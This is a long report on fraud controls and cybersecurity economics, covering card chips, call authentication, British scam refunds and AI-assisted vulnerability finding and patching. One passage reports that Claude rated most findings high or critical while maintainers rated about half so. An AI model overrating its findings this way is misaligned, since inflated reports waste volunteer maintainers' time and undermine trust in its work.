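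Many shops could not comply with the new rule even after buying terminals. In 2016 they were still waiting for payment companies to certify the equipment, and they bore the fraud losses in the meantime. Visa eased the rule that summer. Fuel stations, where a new card reader can mean replacing the whole pump, had until April 2021 to comply. Chips also do not prevent fraud in online purchases, where the buyer only types in the card number.

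### Caller authentication

A caller using internet telephony can often make the recipient's phone display a false number, such as that of the recipient's bank. Under the *STIR/SHAKEN* technical standards, the telephone company where a call starts can attach a digital signature that includes a grade of A, B or C. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means it knows only where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to warn the recipient or block the call.

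The main standards for authenticating calls with a digital signature were ready by 2018. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring phone companies to use the system, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave large companies until June 2021 and some small ones until June 2023. But the signature travels only over internet-based networks and is lost if the call passes through an older switch. TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, found in 2024 that only about four in ten calls still had a signature when they arrived. The FCC proposed rules for the older equipment in April 2025. The British regulator, Ofcom, decided in 2024 not to adopt a similar system for the time being.

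Even a valid signature can be misleading. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had given them an A, the highest caller ID attestation rating. It later agreed to pay a $1 million fine. A scammer can also legally rent a number and receive an accurate A.

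American telephone companies generally don't have to repay people who lose money after a fraudulent call. The FCC can fine a company or order other companies to refuse its calls, but only after finding a violation. The companies therefore have a stronger reason to install the system than to make sure it stops fraud.

### Checking the payee's name

Banks used to route most transfers by account number and ignore the name. A criminal could send a homeowner an invoice with her builder's name but the criminal's account number, and the payment would go through. With a payee check, the homeowner's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name and number match. She sees the answer before she pays, but can usually ignore it.

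Dutch banks began offering such checks in 2017. Britain's largest banking groups followed from 2020, and their checks covered about 90 percent of transfers on the two main payment systems, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). (APP stands for "authorised push payment", a transfer that the victim is tricked into making.) More British banks joined in 2023 and 2024, and a European Union law required eurozone banks to offer the check from October 2025.

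A scammer can get around the check on the payee's name by telling the victim to expect a mismatch. The check doesn't help if the victim means to pay the named person, such as a seller who will never send the goods. British losses in 2025 fit this pattern. UK Finance reports that losses from false invoices and impersonation scams fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

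In the United States, by contrast, people over 60 reported losing $413 million to criminals posing as government officials in 2025, twice as much as the year before. Criminals can use the same AI tools against people in both countries, so better British controls may explain some of the difference. The comparison is rough because the American figures depend on who files a complaint, and British banks had also made changes other than payee checks.

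### Making both banks pay

Many British banks were already reimbursing scam victims under a voluntary code before 2024. Frontier Economics found that in 2023, banks that had signed the code returned 68 percent of the money their customers lost, while other banks returned 17 percent. The bank that held the mule account, which received the stolen money, generally paid nothing, even though it was often best placed to notice a new account that took in large sums from strangers and was emptied within minutes.

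Since October 7, 2024, the victim's bank has had to reimburse eligible losses of up to £85,000, normally within five business days. It may make a small deduction, and the receiving bank covers half of the reimbursement. The victim's bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts.

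The rule had the most effect on banks that had previously paid the least. One bank outside the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the new liability had prompted its chief executive to lead a review of its controls. The bank then installed machine-learning models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Banks in the code mostly said the rule had sped up work they were already planning, especially against mule accounts.

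The five banks with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 percent. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that liability drove the improvement. Some of the difference probably has other causes, because banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway, and banks with weak controls have more easy improvements to make. The interviews add support for the liability explanation.

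### What the British evaluation found

Frontier Economics evaluated the first year of the rule for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Scam losses on the main payment system were about 21 percent lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group, and Frontier Economics doesn't claim to know how much of the fall the rule caused.

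UK Finance's figures seem to contradict this. They show a 19 percent rise in losses from such scams in 2025, to £576.4 million, Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers reported in June 2026. But UK Finance counts a loss in the year the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics uses the date of the scam. Victims of investment scams may take a year or more to realize that the investment was fake, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 probably concerned payments made before the rule.

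This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows a limit of the good result. To compare periods fairly, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Its figures are therefore a poor measure of slow investment scams, one of the types for which UK Finance recorded its highest losses ever.

The share of victims' losses that banks reimbursed rose from 54 to 65 percent. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure, 88 percent, because it leaves out claims that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics found no evidence for critics' worry that mandatory refunds will make customers careless. Only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, so most had little reason to change their behavior.

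Much less is known about how the controls affect legitimate payments. In the evaluation's technical report, Frontier Economics quotes one firm as having "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Firms described extra questions, delays and closed accounts, and one worried about businesses that couldn't pay their staff on time. The financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays. But the banks provided no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had stopped, so nobody can tell whether the controls are too strict.

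The banks reimbursed the same total as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. Prevention, claims handling and paperwork cost them an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, not counting the inconvenience to customers.

### Singapore and Australia

As of June 2026, Britain was still the only country that required refunds for these scams, according to Seers. Singapore's rules, in force since December 2024, cover phishing scams in which the criminal steals login details and makes the payment himself. If the bank failed in a listed duty, such as sending real-time alerts, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company failed to block certain fraudulent text messages, the telephone company bears the loss. If both complied, the victim gets nothing.

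Australia passed a law in February 2025 that allows the government to impose anti-scam duties on banks, telephone companies and online platforms. A company that neglects these duties faces heavy fines and may have to compensate victims, but refunds are not automatic. The law left much of the detail to later codes for each industry.

Both countries try to reach companies that British refund rules leave out. UK Finance says that 66 percent of British payment scams begin online and 17 percent through telephone networks, yet only banks have to reimburse the victims. As the banks' trade body, it would like others to share the cost, but it also has some evidence that earlier intervention works. When it shared intelligence with a large online platform, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent advertisements. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the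 British rules for December 2026.

### Where the fraud goes

*Displacement* means that criminals blocked in one place move to another that lacks the control. After Britain introduced chip cards, criminals copied the magnetic stripes on British cards and used the copies in countries whose terminals still accepted them. Fraud committed abroad with British cards rose from about £83 million in 2005 to £230 million in 2008.

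When American shops installed chip terminals, some card fraud moved online. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud rose by $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so displacement doesn't account for the whole increase in remote fraud.

Scams on British bank transfers may also be moving abroad. Losses on scam payments to other countries, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics can't say how much of this the rule caused. If it caused the whole £39 million increase, that would offset more than half of the £73 million reduction in losses. Frontier Economics also estimates that the rule may have prevented another £18 million a year in scams that victims had not yet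 reported. With both adjustments, the result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million.

A hypothetical example shows why a few missing adopters matter so much. Ten payment channels each lose £10 million a year to fraud. A control stops all fraud in any channel that adopts it, but half of the blocked fraud moves to channels that haven't adopted it.

| Channels with the control | Fraud blocked there | Fraud that moves elsewhere | Fall in total losses |
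|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £50 million | £25 million | £25 million |
| 9 | £90 million | £45 million | £45 million |
| 10 | £100 million | None | £100 million |

The first nine channels to adopt the control achieve less than half of the possible benefit, and the tenth provides the rest. Until the tenth adopts it, its customers lose £55 million a year instead of £10 million because of the other nine channels' defenses. In reality, some criminals would turn to other crimes, and a single channel might not be able to absorb so much fraud.

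Rules that determine who pays for fraud can encourage companies to adopt defenses. As more American shops installed chip terminals, those without them became more attractive to counterfeiters and also had to pay for the fraud, so delay became more expensive. Such rules work only on companies within their jurisdiction. Britain can make a British bank pay half of a victim's loss, but it can't require this of a foreign bank that receives the money.

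## What AI-assisted defense can and cannot speed up

A software flaw stays useful to attackers until somebody has found it, confirmed it, and written, released and installed a fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and it can draft many of the fixes. It has helped less with confirming flaws, which still depends heavily on people. There is little sign so far that it has made hospitals or utilities install fixes sooner.

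### Finding flaws

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code for vulnerabilities, found its first real flaw in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Help Net Security reports that Big Sleep found 20 flaws in open-source projects in August 2025.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. A few months later, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in a newer version of the browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare used the model to find about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and thought it raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic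 is advertising its own model, but Mozilla and Cloudflare could easily have contradicted a false claim about their software.

### Confirming that a flaw is real

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By November 2, 2026, its models had produced 37,966 *candidates*, or possible flaws that nobody had checked when the models flagged them. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

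A real bug may not be a security problem. Suppose a program crashes when it reads a malformed settings file. If only the machine's owner can edit that file, an attacker gains nothing from the crash. The maintainers have to decide whether they guarantee the program's safety in that situation, and a model that reads only the code may be unable to determine what they guaranteed.

Curl, a widely used data transfer program, shows how much checking this can take. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) says that of the first five flaws Mythos reported in curl, the maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability. In late October curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service for maintainers who are willing to check the results themselves. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) says that of 34 reports the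 project published, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and were still assessing nine.

Curl had real flaws as well as false alarms. The project brought forward its October release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

Claude also tends to overrate the severity of findings. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same set. A volunteer who gets ten reports marked urgent has to read all ten to identify the five or six that are.

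In October Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). One workaround was to send unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. This gets the information out sooner, but it shifts the checking from paid security firms to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

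### Writing fixes

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested AI-written fixes under controlled conditions in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organizers had hidden flaws. Together they found 54 of the hidden flaws (86 percent) and fixed 43 (68 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers hadn't planted and wrote fixes for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

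At ten times that price, drafting a fix for each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November would cost less than $8 million, so the price of running the models probably isn't what delays fixes. But maintainers have stricter requirements than the competition's. A fix must not only stop the attack and pass the tests but also fit code that they will look after for years.

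Google's CodeMender agent writes code fixes, then uses tools, including a model that compares the old and new code, to check that the fixes haven't broken anything. In October 2025, Google said CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, or about three a week. Google's researchers reviewed every fix before submitting it.

Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source projects can. Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning a customer's code and suggesting fixes, helped customers patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability. Anthropic suggests, plausibly, that companies are faster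 because their own staff can change the code as soon as they find a flaw, whereas an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and private coordination.

SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security still required a human to approve each fix after Anthropic upgraded the tool to its Mythos 5 model in August 2026.

Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026) describes how Ted Ts'o submitted 41,197 new lines of code in November, late in the preparation of a Linux release. Ts'o maintains ext4, a part of Linux that stores files on disk. Most of the lines were tests, and AI had written most of the bug fixes. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and decides what goes into it, reluctantly accepted the code but pointed out that both people and AI still add bugs when they fix things. He argued that a bug that has stayed hidden for years is subtle, and that fixing it means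 changing subtle code. An error in ext4 could destroy the files of people whom no hacker would have attacked.

### The Project Glasswing backlog

Anthropic's dashboard for tracking its open-source reports is the best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the first version, from May, and the November version is still online.

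| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The security company Tuskira calculated from the May figures that Anthropic was reporting about 25 flaws a day while maintainers visibly fixed one or two, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. Maintainers usually acknowledged reports within hours, so they weren't ignoring them. The article describes all 1,596 flaws as verified, but Anthropic had sent most of them unchecked.

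The patched shares are lower bounds for three reasons. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic has to search for these fixes itself and can miss them. Some reports are false alarms and need no fix. Maintainers had also had little time to work on the newest reports, and by convention they get 90 days before the finder publishes the details.

A shortage of time was a weaker explanation for the unpatched flaws in November than in May. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60 percent of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later.

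Maintainers seem to fix serious flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of about 530 serious flaws (14 percent) and 22 of the roughly 1,000 others (about 2 percent). The overall patch rate therefore makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is.

Garrity, of VulnCheck, is much harsher. He points out that in November, Anthropic's detailed public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. The count on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, and it is unclear why the two records differ. Garrity's own list has 442 CVE entries that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete and the dashboard is more accurate. He also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which is unfair to the maintainers because Anthropic had not yet told them about most candidates.

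He also found that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442. The backlog has not yet caused a visible wave of attacks, though this count can't include flaws that are still secret.

Outsiders can't fully settle these arguments because they have to take Anthropic's totals on trust until the details of the findings come out. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding in the ledger so that people can later check that it hasn't changed the details.

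EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to shorten the deadline for maintainers to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, starting in January 2027. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. That makes 30 days reasonable for a maintainer who can start at once, but not for one with a long queue. If a project misses the deadline, attackers could learn how the flaw works before users have a patch.

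### Whether the flood of AI patches has peaked

Linux has far more maintainers than most open-source projects, and they have struggled too. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds wrote that bug reports made with AI had made the Linux security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to PC Gamer's *The continued flood of AI reports*. Many people used AI to find a bug and then only reported it. He still expected the work to be worthwhile, because each bug found and fixed improves the code. But he worried about burnout in small teams, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*.

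By October the maintainers of Linux's networking code were "completely overwhelmed", according to Jakub Kicinski, one of the maintainers. They were using several AI models to help review patches, but he said these "can only do so much", according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*. Phoronix's *Linux Networking Diverts 50+ Fixes To Next Kernel* reports that they postponed more than 50 less urgent fixes to the next version. That version, Linux 7.4, began with 19,671 changes, compared with the previous record of 16,267, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*. Torvalds thought AI was the main reason for the increase.

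Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* explains that the maintainer of BPF, a part of Linux that runs small programs inside the core of the system, had told Linus Torvalds that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports. On November 8 Torvalds called this a sign that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", but thought that most other areas had not reached that point. The Register's headline the next day, "Linus Torvalds sees signs AI-prompted patch flood has peaked", was less cautious. Neither Torvalds nor the maintainer gave counts, and a huge ext4 submission arrived about two weeks later.

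BPF may have been early because its developers were already using AI to review new code before accepting it. Such review is probably the most valuable use of AI for slow adopters. If developers catch a flaw before release, nobody has to report it, and a hospital never has to install a patch for it.

### Releasing and installing fixes

Software makers can now release many more fixes than before. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Google found and fixed 1,072 bugs in Chrome in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

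An open-source fix often has to go through more steps before it reaches users. Tuskira notes that a single flaw in ImageMagick, a program for processing pictures, can affect 18 or more software packages, each of which needs an update. It estimates that a fix reaches an organization's machines three to five months after the flaw is privately reported. This estimate is rough, and Tuskira has a commercial interest in the problem. A simple example with invented numbers shows why faster fixes may not shorten the total time by much.

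| Stage | Days now | Days if AI confirms and fixes the flaw instantly |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | 10 | 0 |
| Write the fix | 14 | 0 |
| Wait for the next release | 16 | 16 |
| Supplier adds the fix to its product | 40 | 40 |
| Hospital tests and installs it | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 96 |

AI does two of the jobs instantly, but the total time falls by only a fifth. That saving also comes before the patch is released, when attackers can't yet study it. So far AI has done less to shorten the more dangerous period after release, and it has increased the number of patches that organizations have to install.

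Even rich organizations have needed many more people to patch flaws. According to Hendrix and Faler, Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch those that Mythos had found. A small utility with one operator can't hire on that scale.

AI could help an organization decide which patches to install first. Tuskira gives the example of a company that has 1,200 copies of the web server nginx when a critical flaw is found in it. The flaw might affect only copies with a particular feature switched on, and an attacker might be able to reach only some of those. In the example, checking for both conditions leaves three copies that need emergency work. But the company must already know where all 1,200 copies are and how it has configured them.

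Better testing would address one of the main reasons hospitals wait to install patches. Ee and Kraprayoon report that the US government's UPGRADE program is spending more than $40 million on tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a digital replica of a hospital's network, where staff could test a patch without endangering patients. The program is a sensible response, but so far it only suggests that AI might speed up installation.

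Automatic updating has a much longer record and doesn't need AI. Phones and browsers have installed their own updates for years. Microsoft offers some business customers "hotpatches" that install without a restart, cutting planned Windows restarts from 12 a year to four. This removes much of the delay from waiting for a convenient time to restart. But automatic updating lets one bad update reach many computers at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Ee and Kraprayoon would give AI defenses more autonomy gradually, keeping people in control of critical decisions until the tools have proved reliable.

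Installing patches faster doesn't help when no patch exists. But AI might make some of the missing patches easier to write. OVHcloud's engineers had to write their own fixes for old versions of PHP, and adapting an existing fix to old code seems like a good task for an AI model with a person checking its work. This would work best for open-source programs. Usually only the manufacturer of a pump controller has its source code, and the manufacturer may not want to update a product it stopped selling years ago.

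Some ordinary defenses also work without a patch. *Egress filtering*, which blocks unexpected outbound connections from a server, stopped every public Log4Shell exploit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance briefing that Help Net Security describes.

### The case for optimism

Narayanan and Kapoor are encouraged by automated bug-finding tools such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but their Knight Institute reply to Thompson points out that defenders paid for most of the work and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in nine years.

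The history of fuzzing is good evidence that a powerful bug-finding tool needn't favor attackers, even when everyone has it. But a fuzzer only produces a crash, and an attacker usually needed considerable skill to turn the crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview can both find the bug and write the exploit. The history of fuzzing is therefore weaker evidence about a tool that also removes the attacker's need for skill.

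Defenders' deeper access helps most with private code, such as a bank's own payment system, which outsiders can't read. With open-source software, attackers can read the same code, so defenders' main advantage is that they may get the best models a few months earlier.

Another reason for optimism, familiar from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, is that the flaws in a program that never changes eventually run out. To judge how many remain, two teams can search the same program separately and compare their lists. If one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, the first team has found half of what the second found. That suggests the program has about 200 flaws in all. If only four were on both lists, the estimate would be 2,000. (Both estimates are probably too low, because the teams will tend to find the same easy flaws.)

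There is little sign yet that AI has found nearly all software flaws. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier, so the weaker model had missed most of them. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. The more than 1,600 duplicates that VulnCheck counted in Anthropic's ledger in November are therefore little evidence that other people were finding the flaws first, which is how VulnCheck interpreted them.

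Real programs also keep changing. Linux grew by more than half a million lines, including comments and blank lines, in roughly the two weeks before the first test version of 7.4. Suppose that every three months a project's developers add 50 flaws, then find and fix a fifth of all the flaws in the program. The number left settles at 200. If AI raises the share they fix to half, it settles at 50. If developers also use AI to write so much more code that they add 100 flaws every three months, it settles at 100. Defenders are still better off than at the start, but the number never reaches zero because developers keep adding flaws.

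Safer programming languages can remove whole classes of flaw. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers often exploit this to take control. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. As Google wrote more of Android's new code in such languages, memory errors fell from 76 percent of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. AI could make it cheaper to rewrite old programs in these languages.

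About two thirds of the public CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, so the potential gain from using memory-safe languages is large. But one of the most alarming flaws was a missing check in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, and a programmer can make that mistake in any language. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine.

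The optimistic case is strongest for large companies' new software and weakest for the software that small utilities and clinics already have. A clinic benefits from a safer program only after installing it, and a water plant's controller may run its original code for another ten years. Many of these organizations also have no use for a code scanner, because they buy their software and can't change it. A hospital that writes its own programs could use one, but somebody there still has to decide whether a suggested fix is safe.

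### Giving defenders the models first

Project Glasswing's named launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). None of the named partners was a hospital, a water utility or a specialist maker of industrial controllers. Ee and Kraprayoon add that most of the partners were large American companies.

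Starting with big software makers was reasonable, since a clinic with access to Mythos could do little to fix Windows. Leaving out the makers of specialized equipment was a more serious omission, because few others can fix a flaw in a controller or an infusion pump.

The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that in June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in energy, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that an attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, but it excludes small utilities, which matter mainly because there are so many of them. They could still benefit if their suppliers or security contractors had access. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving priority to companies that already protect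 many customers, such as cloud providers and firms that run security for others.

OpenAI has favored wider access with different levels of safeguards. It gave approved defenders a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI's Daybreak product as similar to Glasswing. Wider access reaches more defenders, but it also makes an attacker more likely to get through the vetting. Ee and Kraprayoon's complaint that access alone does not give trailing-edge organizations working defenses applies to OpenAI's program too.

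Restricting access to a model makes it harder for researchers to check Anthropic's claims about it and delays its legitimate benefits for everyone else. The Decoder also notes that Anthropic sells protection against the kind of attack it warns about. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the warning false.

In June Anthropic expected rivals to have comparable models within six to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 came out only two months later. In early September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 of more than 26,000 candidate open-source flaws as patched. Glasswing's partners had fixed others in their own products, and Mozilla's 271 fixes alone made the head start worth having. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, and it warns that users may not have installed the fix.

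## Why organizations underinvest in security

An organization may leave a known flaw open because fixing it would cost more than the organization itself expects to lose. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on other people an *externality*. A shop that loses its customers' card numbers, for example, pays for an investigation, but the customers and their banks have to deal with the fraud. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such externalities may lead even rational private firms to invest too little in security.

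Suppose a breach would cost a firm $2 million and other people $8 million, and a control costing $20,000 a year would prevent it.

| Yearly chance of a breach | Expected saving for the firm | Expected saving for everyone | Does the firm buy the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $10,000 | No, and it isn't worth buying |
| 0.5% | $10,000 | $50,000 | No, though it is worth buying |
| 2% | $40,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

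The firm's interest conflicts with society's whenever the chance is between 0.2 and 1 percent. If AI raises the chance from 0.5 to 2 percent, buying the control is in the firm's own interest.

But the firm first has to believe the new figure, and its own history is little help. If the annual risk of a breach is 0.5 percent, the firm has a 98 percent chance of getting through five years without one, and at 2 percent the chance is still 90 percent. A manager who has seen five years without a breach therefore can't tell which risk the firm faced.

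The table also assumes that blocked attackers give up. If half of them broke into a similar firm instead, the control would save society $25,000 in the middle row, which is still more than it costs.

### Murphy and Stone's argument

Murphy and Stone consider what happens when the risk of attack rises at firms whose budgets assume it is low. They contrast trailing-edge organizations with leading-edge ones such as Google, which take the risk seriously and can change their defenses quickly, and they argue that most firms are not like Google.

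Trailing-edge organizations have often escaped serious harm because skilled attackers were scarcer than vulnerable targets. A break-in needed capable people at most stages, from choosing a victim to finding a way through its network. Many people with those skills could earn a good living as programmers, and those who chose crime risked arrest. Skilled attackers therefore had little reason to spend time on a badly defended firm with little to steal. Murphy and Stone call this protection "security by obscurity". After a year without a damaging attack, such a firm saw no reason to increase its security budget.

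AI could make attacks profitable against firms that are now protected because attacking them costs more than it brings in. If an attack on such a firm takes $3,000 worth of skilled labor and brings in $1,000 on average, a criminal looking for profit won't launch it. If AI cuts the cost to $100, every similar firm becomes worth attacking. Murphy and Stone expect AI to run more of each attack without supervision and to let people with little training launch one. They also expect it to hide clues that investigators rely on, such as reused malware and the hours an attacker works.

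Attacks will probably also come sooner after a flaw becomes public, and a patch may help attackers find flaws other than the one it fixes. In 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar one that had no patch.

Trailing-edge firms tend to spend more on security only after a successful attack. Murphy and Stone think this will work badly if attacks increase across the economy, because many firms will then compete to hire the same few specialists. Modernizing old systems also takes months or years, and Equifax had been trying to do so for two years when attackers got in.

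Murphy and Stone conclude that the offense-defense balance matters little for organizations that hardly invest in defense. They want governments to change organizations' incentives to invest by letting victims of data breaches sue negligent firms and by subsidizing security services for small firms.

### Testing the argument

Murphy and Stone take some of their evidence of weak defenses from a survey published by two British ministries, the technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office. The next edition, DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), covers 2,112 businesses surveyed from August to December 2025.

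| Share of British businesses with | Figure Murphy and Stone cite | 2025/2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 32% | 34% |
| Two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | 40% | 47% |
| Staff training on security in the past year | 19% | 19% |

Only the rise in two-factor authentication is clearly more than sampling error. The averages mostly describe very small firms. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 90 percent used two-factor authentication and 84 percent trained their staff, compared with 43 and 14 percent of businesses with fewer than ten. Apart from schools and colleges, the survey leaves out public bodies, including public hospitals and local councils.

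The survey supports the claim that firms see little reason to spend more. Businesses that had noticed a breach or attack put the median cost of their worst one at £0, and 95 percent put it at £4,000 or less. A manager could reasonably decide that such attacks don't justify an expensive new system. But these figures are weak evidence about rare disasters, which a survey of this size can't measure well. If one breach in 1,000 costs £1 million and the rest cost nothing, the median is £0 but the average is £1,000.

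The evidence that damage leads to investment is weaker. After a breach or attack, 61 percent of businesses acted to prevent another, most often by changing staff training or similar practices. The other 39 percent may have had good reason not to act, since most of the incidents were minor. Managers told interviewers that news of large attacks on other companies had made some boards pay more attention. The share of businesses with a board member responsible for security rose from 27 to 31 percent, but the share that trained their staff didn't change.

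The surge in attacks that Murphy and Stone predicted had not appeared by the end of 2025. In one survey, the share of businesses that noticed a breach or attack stayed at 43 percent, and the share hit by ransomware fell from 3 to 1 percent. This is weak evidence against their prediction, because the survey ended months before Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 came out and counts only attacks that firms noticed.

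Murphy and Stone's economic account also fits criminals better than hostile states. The attackers who locked operators out of small-town water systems in July 2026 probably wanted to cause disruption, so a town's lack of money did not protect it. Murphy and Stone may also be wrong, at least for now, that AI hides an attacker's identity, since Google's analysts found that current AI attack frameworks leave more traces.

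There may also be few damaging attacks because attackers hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't always predict the damage. The group accused of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it hadn't meant to cause widespread shortages.

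### How much security is worth buying

Even a firm that knows its risk exactly should spend less on security than it expects to lose. The standard model comes from a 2002 paper by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, which Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) explain in *Investing in Cybersecurity*. The firm chooses how much to spend, *z*, to make this net benefit as large as possible:

(v − S(z)) × L − z

- *v* is the chance of a breach if the firm spends nothing more.
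- *S(z)* is the chance that remains after it spends z.
- *L* is what the breach would cost the firm.

In the model, each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would save it less than a dollar. For two broad families of S(z), Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other cases.

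The firm in the first example has an expected loss of $10,000, so the rule caps its spending at about $3,700. Suppose that spending z dollars divides its risk by 1 + z/2,500. If it spends $2,500, its expected loss falls to $5,000, for a total cost of $7,500. If it spends $5,000, its expected loss falls to about $3,300, but the total cost rises to about $8,300. The firm therefore does best by spending $2,500 and accepting half of the original risk.

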